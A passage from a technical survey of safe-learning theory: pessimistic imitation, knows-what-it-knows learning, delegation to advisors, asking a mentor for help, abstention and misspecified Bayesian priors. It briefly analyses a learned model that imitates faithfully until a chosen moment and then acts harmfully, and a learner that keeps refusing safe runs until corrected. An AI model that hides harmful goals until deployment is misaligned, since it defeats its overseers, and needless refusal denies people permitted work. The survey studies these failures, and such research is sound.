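Cohen and colleagues also show that if an event is very unlikely when the demonstrator always acts, it remains unlikely when the imitator takes over. This result holds however bad the event is. But with the values above and a run of 1,000 rounds, the theorem gives a useful bound only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about 10 to the power of minus 1.5 million.

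For catastrophes that depend on a single action, a simpler argument gives a much better bound. As long as the true model is in the plausible set, the probability that the imitator takes any given action by itself is no higher than the demonstrator's probability of taking it. Asking the demonstrator adds at most θ times that probability, so the total is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's probability, which is never more than double. If the demonstrator would take a catastrophic action with a probability of at most 10⁻¹² in any situation, the chance of such an action over a million rounds is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶, plus the chance that the true model drops out of the set. The general theorem is weaker because it covers events that depend on a series of actions, over which the factors of 1 + θ multiply.

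The chance that the true model drops out is at most α/w, so a designer can reduce this limit by lowering α, but S grows as 1/α³. Reducing the limit from 5 per cent to one in a million means dividing α by 50,000, which multiplies S by more than 10¹⁴.

### Whether the imitator asks too often

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post by the first author on both papers, presented the imitator to other alignment researchers. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training doesn't produce a system with goals of its own. The danger for the imitator would be a model on its list that predicts the demonstrator perfectly until a chosen moment and then predicts a harmful action. As long as the true model is also in the plausible set, such a model can't make the imitator take the harmful action, because the imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible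 model gives the action. The disagreement between the models makes the imitator ask the demonstrator, whose answer counts against the false model.

Christiano objected in the discussion that the number of queries might grow in proportion to 1/w, which could make it impractically large. He wanted it to grow with the logarithm of 1/w instead, as the bound on a Bayesian agent's total forecasting error does.

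Cohen and colleagues prove a bound that depends on w even more strongly than Christiano feared. Since α must be smaller than w, S effectively grows as 1/w⁴, so halving w multiplies S by 16. They call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved. Their proof is roundabout, so the imitator may ask far less often than the bound suggests. They also note that the usual error bounds grow with the logarithm of 1/w for a learner that averages over all its models, but in proportion to 1/w for one that relies on its single best model. In theory, the imitator is closer to the second kind.

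A better proof can't make the dependence logarithmic in every case. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely models of the demonstrator. In each model, the demonstrator makes the usual choice on every day but one, and the exceptional day differs from model to model. Making the usual choice on the exceptional day is catastrophic. To keep the chance of this below 5 per cent, a learner can leave at most 50 days unchecked. Any such learner has to ask about 450 times on average before it finds the exceptional day. The imitator asks every day until it finds the exceptional day, about 500 times on average.

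In this example, a learner that averages the models would keep its total forecasting error within the logarithmic limit, but a small total error doesn't make an agent safe.

To handle a small w, Cohen and colleagues mainly propose starting with a period in which the demonstrator makes every choice, as Cohen and Hutter suggested for the pessimistic agent. If half of the models assign high probability to one action and half to another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model. About 100 such observations would raise that weight from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to around one half. The length of this initial period grows with the logarithm of 1/w, as Christiano wanted.

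This works only if most of the false models differ from the truth in their early predictions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the weight of the truth rises very slowly if each observation refutes just one of many similar models. In the example with 1,000 models, 100 uneventful days would raise it only from 1/1,000 to 1/900. If a false model predicts the demonstrator perfectly until some later date, no initial period that ends before then can reduce its weight relative to the truth. If such models start with a combined weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the truth starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the initial period can't raise the weight of the truth above about 2⁻⁵⁰, so 1/w is still at least about 10¹⁵.

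## Asking for help or abstaining when the risk is unknown

The bound on the imitator's requests for help is very large, partly because it holds for any list of probabilistic models. The requests are much easier to count when the list is short and each model makes definite predictions.

### Answering only when the predictors agree

In the simplest version of Christiano's question-answering problem, one of n predictors is good and the others may be malicious. He proposed searching for questions on which they disagree and putting those to the human. In *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, Jessica Taylor objects that a malicious predictor could exploit this search by deliberately disagreeing about a strange question that does harm when the human receives it.

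In Taylor's scheme, questions arrive one at a time, and the system answers each before seeing the next. If the predictors with good records roughly agree, it gives their answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the human, passes on the human's answer and scores each predictor against it. A malicious predictor can no longer choose the question, so it has to wait for a harmful one to come up naturally.

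The predictors may disagree when there is no time to ask for help, for instance while the pressure at a chemical plant is rising. Taylor suggests searching in advance for questions they are likely to disagree on. The search should be weak and should not examine how the predictors work, because a powerful search could again find harmful questions.

Taylor hoped to prove that the number of requests would not be much more than linear in n, and noted that the scheme resembles "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a KWIK learner as one that may answer "I don't know" and then sees the correct output. A run fails if any other answer is inaccurate, and the probability of a failed run may be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound even if the environment chooses the inputs adversarially. The true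 rule must be among the learner's hypotheses.

If the list of hypotheses is finite and the observations contain no noise, the learner can answer when all the hypotheses that fit the data agree and ask for help when they don't. By the same counting argument as for checks that reveal the exact risk, a learner with n hypotheses asks at most n − 1 times. With 100 predictors of the plant engineer's verdict, the system asks at most 99 times and never gives a wrong answer.

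Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two patrons are. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 379 observations. An owner who memorised the outcome for every possible group might need over a million.

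The good predictor serves as the grain of truth here. If all n predictors start with equal weight, the good one has weight w = 1/n, and excess caution causes at most 1/w − 1 requests for help. This bound can't be improved in general, because each false predictor may disagree with the others on only one question.

### What it costs never to be wrong

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes needs far less help. If it follows the majority of the remaining predictors and learns the right answer each time, every mistake eliminates at least half of them. With 1,024 predictors, it makes at most ten mistakes, while a learner that must never be wrong can need 1,023 requests for help. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK learning as a case in which an error incurs infinite loss and an abstention incurs finite loss.

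The difference can be exponential even for simple rules. Suppose a run at the plant is safe exactly when certain of its 40 valves are in the right positions, and the learner doesn't know which valves matter. A learner that guesses "unsafe" whenever it is uncertain makes at most 41 mistakes, by a bound from Li and colleagues. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2²⁰ (about a million) requests.

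All 41 mistakes are refusals of safe runs. For a designer who cares only about explosions, this learner is therefore as safe as the KWIK learner and much less trouble. But someone must tell it afterwards that a refused run would have been safe. Otherwise it keeps refusing, like the guardrail that permanently blocks a harmless setting.

Noise also raises the number of requests, because one answer no longer eliminates a hypothesis. Li and colleagues' method for estimating the bias of a coin to within ε needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that is about 18,400 tosses.

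### Delegating to an advisor

An agent's mistake may lead it into a trap that limits what it can do afterwards, whereas a predictor's mistake need not have this effect. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) applies a similar rule to Markov decision processes with traps. In every round the agent either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor. When it delegates, it observes both the advisor's action and the next state. The agent has N equally weighted hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and one of them is true.

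In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that destroy long-term value and must have a probability greater than ε of taking some action that is optimal in the long run. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that an earlier version of the theory required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice. Under the weaker conditions, the advisor can be quite incompetent. For example, in a bandit whose arms are all safe, an advisor that picks arms at random is good enough if ε is small. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would have linear regret, so the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

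At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and adopts a policy that is optimal under it. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on its list predicts that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If so, the agent delegates to the advisor, and otherwise it acts by itself. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent takes only actions that the real advisor might take, and those are safe.

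Delegation also produces evidence. When the agent delegates, the advisor has a probability above ε of taking the proposed action under the hypothesis the agent drew, and zero probability under another hypothesis. If the advisor takes the action, the agent can rule out the second hypothesis. If the advisor keeps choosing something else, the first becomes less probable. With an ε of 0.1, a few dozen delegations are usually enough to distinguish the two.

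The agent also drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η. This could remove the true hypothesis, but the martingale bound limits the probability of that to ηN, since the true hypothesis starts with weight 1/N. A lower threshold is safer but keeps more false hypotheses, so the agent delegates more often.

Let h be the agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of future rounds it cares about. Kosoy proves that, with the best choice of η and interval length, total regret grows at most as h^(3/4). The agent delegates on the order of h^(1/4) times, with a small probability of delegating more. For a horizon of 10¹² rounds, h^(3/4) is 10⁹ and h^(1/4) is 1,000. But the regret bound also contains a factor of about N^(3/2). With 100 hypotheses, two actions and an ε of 0.1, it improves on the trivial bound only for horizons longer than about 5 × 10¹³ rounds, even if recoverable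 mistakes cause almost no loss and we ignore an unspecified constant.

An agent that delegates too often loses only the difference between the advisor's performance and the best possible, so excess caution loses little if the advisor is competent. The guarantee against traps is limited because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a trap can remove at most all later reward. A regret of 1 per cent of the total is therefore compatible with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything.

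The condition that the advisor never destroys long-term value is also hard to meet when danger is already present. If an explosion could happen at any moment until somebody opens a valve, every delay loses some long-term value. The advisor must then know exactly what to do, even though a designer may most want the agent to know better than the advisor in such cases.

### Regret as a loss of survival chances

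Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and it has to compute a posterior weight for each. Plaut and colleagues avoid both requirements by assuming that a safe action remains fairly safe when the situation changes slightly. In each round of their model, the agent receives a list of n numbers, such as sensor readings, as input. It then either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do with that input.

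The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of these payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. Regret is the logarithm of this product for the actions the mentor would take on the same inputs, minus the logarithm of the product for the agent's actions. If the mentor would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving, an agent with a regret of 0.01 has about a 98 per cent chance.

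As the number of rounds T grows, both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should tend to zero. Regret accumulates from round to round, but the total can still be smaller when T is larger because the agent knows T in advance and behaves more cautiously in longer runs.

The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent can therefore learn about safety only from the mentor's choices. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe in a round must never fall below some positive minimum. Plaut and colleagues suggest that perhaps nobody should build a high-stakes application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

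### Safe actions on similar inputs

The assumption of local generalisation replaces the prior. Let x be the current input and x′ an earlier one. If the agent does on x what the mentor would do on x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's on x by at most L times the distance between x and x′. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location.

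This allows an action to be dangerous, but not in situations arbitrarily close to ones where the mentor would take it. If an action is certain to cause a catastrophe on some input, and the mentor would certainly avoid it there, that input must be at least 1/L away from every input on which the mentor would take the action. Suppose the fast setting is right when the feedstock is 99.0 per cent pure but certain to blow up the plant at 98.9 per cent. With purity measured in percentage points, L must then be at least 10, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to L.

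A different distance measure could put the two kinds of feedstock further apart and so reduce L. The agent doesn't have to know L or construct such a measure, but it must be able to tell how far the current input is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn.

### How small risks add up to disaster

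Local generalisation isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent makes Q requests in T rounds, then in the worst case its regret is at least of order

L · √(T/(Q + 1)).

If Q grows more slowly than T, this goes to infinity. In some environments, the agent's chance of survival then tends to zero as runs get longer, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe.

The proof uses inputs drawn evenly from the interval between 0 and 1, which it divides into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is also safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to L/(2f) in the middle and averages L/(4f). The safe action can differ from section to section, so a request in one reveals nothing about the others. If there are many more sections than requests, the agent has to guess in most rounds and guesses wrong about half the time.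 Its regret is then about

(T/2) · L/(4f) = LT/(8f).

With few sections, the agent could learn the safe action in each. If there are as many sections as rounds, the regret is only about L/8. The proof therefore uses an intermediate number of sections, f = √(QT).

If L = 1 and an agent makes T^(2/3) requests, then over a million rounds it makes 10,000 requests and f is 100,000. The regret is about 1.25, so the agent has about a 29 per cent chance of surviving. Over 10¹² rounds, the regret is about 12.5 and the chance of survival is about four in a million. In the million-round case, no single wrong action has a risk above five in a million, and the danger comes from taking hundreds of thousands of such risks.

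The environment is also unusually hard to learn, because the safe actions follow no pattern. The VC dimension of a class of policies measures this difficulty. For two actions, it is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of choices. In the proof, the VC dimension equals f, which grows without limit as the runs get longer.

### Few mistakes and cheap ones

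The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is easier to learn. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are never too concentrated in a small region. If an adversary can choose any inputs, the result assumes a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Whether a finite VC dimension is enough in that case remains open.

The algorithm combines two rules, one to limit the number of mistakes and one to limit the harm from each.

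1. It runs Hedge, a relative of Exp3 that keeps a weight for every policy. With a small probability p in each round, it asks the mentor and shifts weight away from the policies that would have chosen differently. In most other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and proposes that policy's action.
2. It compares the current input with the earlier inputs on which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar and the mentor took the proposed action. If none is close enough, it asks again. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

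If the inputs are single numbers, d is 1 and T is 10¹², the algorithm asks for help at random in 1 per cent of rounds and treats an input as familiar if a suitable earlier one lies within 10⁻⁸. The agent's choice differs from the mentor's at most about 220,000 times. By local generalisation, each difference adds a risk of at most L × 10⁻⁸, so the total additional risk is at most about 0.002L.

To detect unfamiliar inputs, the algorithm compares each input only with those on which the mentor took the proposed action. If the mentor responds to a request with a different action, a similar input can trigger another request. The inputs that trigger requests therefore need not be well separated, so separation alone doesn't limit the number of requests. Plaut and colleagues handle these cases by noting that the proposed action was a mistake in each one, and Hedge already limits the number of mistakes.

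For two actions, with the other quantities held fixed, the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T. The number of requests is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · log T.

The grain-of-truth assumption here is that the class contains the mentor's policy. An infinite class has no obvious prior weights, so the algorithm approximates it with a finite list of equally weighted policies. The number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so it depends on ln(1/w) instead of 1/w, as Christiano wanted for the imitator. This is possible because the agent is allowed to make mistakes, and local generalisation keeps the loss from each one small. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, the usual choice was catastrophic on a single unpredictable day. Under local generalisation, that day's input would have to look different from the others, so the agent would ask for help.

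The list of policies can be far too long to use. For d = 10 and the same values as before, the bound on its length is about 10⁹⁶, and the algorithm must keep a weight for every policy on it.

### From survival to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. Plaut and colleagues therefore ended with the open problem of whether an agent in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets can also earn nearly as much as its mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, under much the same assumptions.

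They compare the reward the agent earns with what the mentor would have earned alone from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, this comparison counts all the reward the agent loses afterwards. Cohen and Hutter's comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so it leaves this loss out.

The proof has three steps.

1. Take a learner that sees the mentor's choice in every round and makes at most d mistakes. If it sees only k of the T choices on average, it makes at most about dT/k mistakes.
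2. Add the rule for unfamiliar inputs, with a distance limit of r. Each mistake now adds a risk of at most Lr, so the total is at most LrdT/k.
3. Let the "risk" stand for any difference between the states that the agent's action leads to and those the mentor's would have led to. If these differences add up to at most R, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states stays within R of the mentor's throughout the run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent loses little more than RT in total.

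The third step works because the agent never observes payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The bound therefore holds for every possible meaning of "risk" at once.

With the best choice of k and r, both the lost reward and the number of requests grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. The table shows the values of the two papers' powers of T for T = 10¹² rounds, leaving out all other factors.

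| Numbers per input, n | Survival regret, first paper | Share of rounds with a request, first paper | Survival regret and lost reward per round, extension | Share of rounds with a request, extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 14% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 52% | 0.28 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 93% | 0.87 | 87% |

A plant with 100 sensors has n = 100, so these bounds allow its controller to ask for help nearly all the time. The logarithm loosens the bounds further, so for n = 10 the first paper's regret bound falls below 1 only after about 4 × 10⁴¹ rounds, even if every other factor is 1. The bounds are this loose because the agent must ask in every region of the input space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" for large n, and suggest that starting with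 a set of recorded examples could remove the need to ask throughout the space.

Kosoy's agent avoids this exponential growth, but only by assuming finitely many states, which means it could ask about every one in a long enough run. The agent can also outperform a mediocre advisor, whereas the extension guarantees only that its agent does nearly as well as its mentor. The extension allows infinitely many states and requires no posterior over environments, but it needs perfect measurements of the distance between states. In practice, a designer would have to rely on software that detects unfamiliar inputs, which is still unreliable.

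### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow. Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option to abstain, which always earns 0. The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and in each round it either commits to that policy or abstains. Committing earns at most 1 unit on average but can lose any amount. The agent sees a noisy reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

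Two assumptions replace the mentor's information. Committing earns a positive reward on one fully familiar input, the origin, and the average reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent therefore knows that committing on an input at distance D can't lose much more than LD units. When D is small, it can commit and see what happens without risking a large loss.

Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent must take an input's distance D from the origin into account. Suppose the inputs come from a distribution whose average distance from the origin is infinite, and committing earns 1 − LD. An agent that commits in the first round regardless of the input then has infinite expected regret, and waiting a fixed number of rounds first doesn't help. Standard bandit algorithms have this weakness because they begin by trying every arm.

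Even a cautious algorithm cannot guarantee sublinear regret when every input in a run of T rounds is at distance T from the origin. Suppose committing always earns 1 in one possible world and 1 − LT in another. An agent that never commits loses T units in the good world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 units in the bad one. With L = 1 and a million rounds, committing once in the bad world loses 999,999 units, about as much as abstaining in every round of the good world.

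Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin. Outside the region it always abstains, so it never corrects its pessimism there. Inside, it divides the region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. This optimism keeps it from getting stuck with a false belief that a cube is dangerous.

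If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(D ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. This is sublinear for every fixed n, but the power of the logarithm makes it even weaker in high dimensions than the bounds with a mentor. For n = 1 and 10¹² rounds, the first term is about 8 per cent of T if L + σ² is 1. For n = 10, it falls below T only after roughly 10³⁹⁰ rounds.

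The last term is the loss from abstaining outside the trusted region. It is negligible if distant inputs are very rare. But if the chance of an input beyond distance D falls only as 1/D, the agent abstains on about 7 per cent of inputs in a million-round run and about 4 per cent in a run of 10¹² rounds. A wider region would reduce this loss but also allow more harmful experiments.

The algorithm can cause harm even inside the region. In a million-round run the radius is about 14, so a single commitment can lose up to about 14L units on average. Liaw and Plaut consider this loss acceptable because a long run can make up for it. They concede that in their model any particular error stops being catastrophic once T is large enough, which is not true of a trap.

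Rare catastrophes on familiar inputs also weaken the bound. At the plant, the risk of an explosion lowers the fast setting's average reward by only 100 units, but it makes the rewards so noisy that σ² in the bound would have to be more than 10¹⁶. Even if each input were a single number, the bound would be useless for runs shorter than about 10⁶⁰ rounds.

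## When no hypothesis in the prior is true

Most of the Bayesian guarantees so far assume that the true hypothesis has some prior weight. Statisticians call a list of hypotheses misspecified if the truth is not on it. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) argues that an agent in the physical world can hardly avoid a misspecified list, because the world involves far more computation than the agent can do, and any list that included an exact description of it would be intractably large. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) points out that although tests can reveal that a list is misspecified, nobody can be sure that a list contains the truth.

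### The closest hypothesis

If the truth is missing from the prior, Bayesian updating still moves weight towards whichever hypothesis predicts best on average. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows by examples that putting prior weight near the closest hypothesis isn't enough to guarantee this concentration. These complications don't arise with only two hypotheses.

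Relative entropy weights each situation by how often it occurs, so the hypothesis closest to the truth can still be badly wrong about a rare danger. Suppose a new unit at the chemical plant sometimes leaks. The leaks are usually just a nuisance, but on the one morning in a million when the feedstock is contaminated, they release toxic gas. The controller has two hypotheses.

| | Leak probability, ordinary morning | Leak probability, contaminated morning | Average relative entropy per day |
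|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hypothesis A | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

A's error has a relative entropy of 2.8 on a contaminated morning, which occurs only once in a million days. B's error on an ordinary morning is only 0.0021, but nearly every morning is ordinary. Averaged over all mornings, A's relative entropy from the truth is therefore about 760 times smaller than B's.

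If the two hypotheses start with equal weight, the odds in favour of A typically reach 2,000 to 1 after about 3,600 days. The chance that a contaminated morning has occurred by then is only 0.4 per cent. A leak on such a morning would multiply the odds in favour of B by 500, but about 3,000 ordinary mornings would cancel that, and contaminated mornings occur on average once in a million days. In the long run, the odds would favour B only if contaminated mornings occurred more often than about once in 1,300 days.

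The total number of leaks wouldn't reveal the mistake either. Over a million days, A predicts about 120,000 leaks, which is too low by half a leak, while chance alone typically changes the total by about 325.

### The effect on a worst-case estimate

Designers use worst-case estimates to guard against errors of this kind, and these work at first, while both hypotheses are in the plausible set. The highest predicted risk for a contaminated morning is then 0.5, which is correct, so a guardrail with a 1 per cent limit on the risk of toxic gas blocks the run.

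Now let α be 0.0005, just small enough for a 95 per cent guarantee if the truth had a prior weight of 0.01. After about 3,600 days, B typically drops out of the plausible set. The extra data makes the guardrail less safe, because the estimate for a contaminated morning falls to 0.001 and the guardrail then allows a run that is 500 times as risky as it calculates.

The proof that the truth stays in the set requires that the inverse of the truth's weight never rises on average. B doesn't meet this condition, because once A has nearly all the weight, the inverse of B's weight rises by about 0.4 per cent a day on average. A smaller α only delays B's removal from the set. Dividing α by 1,000 keeps B in for about another 3,300 days. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has the same weakness because it also leaves out the hypotheses with the least weight.

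Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations, their convergence theorem still holds when no hypothesis in the prior is true, if the hypotheses closest to the truth replace the true one. But the harm bound then applies to the risk according to A, which is 0.001.

A hypothesis that matched A on ordinary mornings and B on contaminated ones would be exactly true. Bayesian updating can't construct it, because it only changes the weights of whole hypotheses already in the prior. Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds based on partial explanations, which could remove the need for such a hypothesis.

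### Slower updating

Tempered updating, a form of generalised Bayesian updating, multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to the observation, raised to a power η between 0 and 1. Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and with a smaller η each observation shifts the weights less. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) proposes the Safe Bayesian algorithm, which learns η from the data. In its experiments, the Safe Bayesian methods had much smaller squared errors than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and did hardly any worse when it was right.

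The algorithm addresses cases where the posterior doesn't concentrate on the closest hypothesis. Roughly, this can happen when a mixture of hypotheses predicts better than any single one. At the plant, the posterior does concentrate on the closest hypothesis, but that hypothesis is A.

Tempering therefore only delays B's elimination. With η = 0.1, B stays in the plausible set for about 36,000 days instead of 3,600. To keep it there for a million days, η would have to be about 0.0036. A false hypothesis that standard updating eliminates in ten days would then survive for more than seven years, and the agent would be needlessly cautious throughout.

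Tempering preserves the guarantee when the list contains the truth. The expected value of (q/p)^η, where q is a rival's probability for the outcome and p is the true probability, is at most 1. The inverse of the truth's weight therefore never rises on average, so the weight's lower limit of δw still applies.

Generalised updating can also score hypotheses by a loss that reflects the task. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* describes standard Bayes as "just fine" for making good probability forecasts, as measured by logarithmic loss, but not for other tasks. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* shows that Bayesian inference can classify suboptimally when classifiers are turned into probabilistic hypotheses in a standard way.

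At the plant, the designer could multiply the loss on contaminated mornings by 10,000. A's average loss would then exceed B's, and the rule would favor B in the long run. But B would still drop out of the plausible set long before the first contaminated morning. If no leak occurred on that morning, which is as likely as not, the rule would count one uneventful day as 10,000 uneventful days and nearly eliminate B. The designer would also have to know in advance which mornings to weight more heavily.

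### Sets of distributions

Another response is to use hypotheses that leave some questions open. A credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, can express the belief that a risk lies between two values without specifying where. An agent with such beliefs chooses the option with the best worst case.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates this rule with bets on an urn that contains an unknown share of red balls. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the next ball is red. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour values the ticket at 50. An agent that knows only that the share is between 30 and 70 per cent will pay at most 30 for a ticket on either colour.

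Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, builds its hypotheses from such sets. In Appel and Kosoy's version, each hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for every action. In each round, nature may choose any distribution in the set, and the choice may depend on everything the learner has done so far. A hypothesis is true if nature always chooses from that hypothesis's sets, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

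The controller could add a hypothesis that puts the probability of a leak between 0.10 and 0.12 on ordinary mornings and between 0.001 and 0.5 on contaminated ones. These are the ranges between A's and B's predictions. The true probabilities are at the upper end of both ranges, so the new hypothesis is true even though A and B are both false. Its worst-case probability of a leak on a contaminated morning is 0.5.

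To learn which hypotheses are true, Appel and Kosoy use a rule that imitates a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor, whose share of the total wealth replaces the posterior weight. The rule sets the market's forecast so that the total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor gains or loses money only when the forecast lies outside the set its hypothesis allows. If the forecast for ordinary mornings is 0.12, B's bettor gradually loses its money, as B lost its weight before. The bettor for the ranges loses nothing, so the worst case of 0.5 remains under consideration.

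The bettor for a true hypothesis would profit steadily from inaccurate forecasts. No bettor can win more than all the wealth, so the total inaccuracy is limited. For n hypotheses, the expected squared Hellinger distances between the forecasts and the true set sum to at most ln(2n/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 8.3. Appel and Kosoy's definition of the squared distance includes a factor of ½ that the earlier definition omits, so the limit is 16.6 by the earlier definition. The corresponding limit for an ordinary Bayesian mixture that contains the truth is 10.6.

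A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 on an arm whose reward is always 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 satisfies the guarantee but is too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a bettor that profits whenever the forecasts overestimate the reward. With 95 per cent probability, this limits the total overestimate to about 4,100 units in a million rounds.

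### Regret against the worst case

For these hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy define regret as

T · V − (the learner's expected total reward),

where V is the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees if the hypothesis is true. Their general bound has three parts: the total overestimate, a small term for the chance that the forecasting guarantee fails, and 2T times a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. This coefficient measures, roughly, how much reward a learner can lose per round while finding out almost nothing about which hypothesis is true.

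In robust linear bandits, where linear equations define the sets, the bound grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. It is proportional to the dimension of the space of hypotheses, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound was proportional to its square. For reinforcement learning in T episodes of h steps, with s states and k actions, the regret is at most of order

h · √(s³kT),

again up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). After an adjustment for a difference in how the two papers scale rewards, the new bound is better once T exceeds about s⁷k. With ten states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes.

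These guarantees are only as good as the worst case the true hypothesis allows. A hypothesis that allows any outcome is always true but guarantees nothing. Suppose the only true hypothesis on the list is that the fast setting yields between 0 and 0.9 units a day and the slow setting yields 0.5. The best guaranteed reward is 0.5 units a day. If the fast setting actually yields 0.9 every day, a controller that never runs it forgoes 400,000 units over a million days, but its regret by this definition is zero. Appel and Kosoy accept this limitation because in some of these problems, regret relative to the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

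The guarantees don't protect against catastrophes either. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so rescaling net payoffs to fit would bring back the factor of 1/τ. In the result for reinforcement learning, each episode starts afresh, so no trap can last beyond an episode. Although the learner assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, it still has to try actions to find out which hypothesis is true.

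### From theorems to working agents

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found one that runs in polynomial time for a special case of robust linear bandits. In this case, the average outcome of each arm must satisfy linear equations unknown to the learner, and an adversary may choose anything the equations allow. Its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can achieve a lower power of T. They also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them is very unlikely to exist.

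A simpler version of the algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3). It plays one arm for about T^(2/3) rounds, averages the outcomes to reduce the noise, and checks whether the average fits its current estimate of the possible outcomes. If not, it widens the estimate, which happens at most on the order of log T times. It may never learn about outcomes that the adversary avoids, but it doesn't need to. The estimate starts too narrow, which makes arms look better than they are, so the algorithm tries them. This optimism makes learning fast, but it would be dangerous at the plant.

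In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report building what they call the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. The agent averages over the hypotheses to which its designer can assign probabilities and takes the worst case over the rest.

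An agent that recalculated its worst case from scratch after every observation could abandon a plan it had rightly judged best. To avoid this, the agent keeps a fixed offset for each distribution to record the expected reward from outcomes that can no longer happen. If every hypothesis is a single distribution and has a probability, the method reduces to Bayes' rule. In a test environment where some uncertainties had no probabilities, the agent had lower worst-case regret than classical learners.

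### Agents that model one another

Misspecification is especially hard to avoid when the environment contains other learners, because the best replies to a class of strategies may lie outside that class. This difficulty leads to Kalai and Lehrer's grain of truth problem, which is to find a large class of strategies that contains its own best replies.

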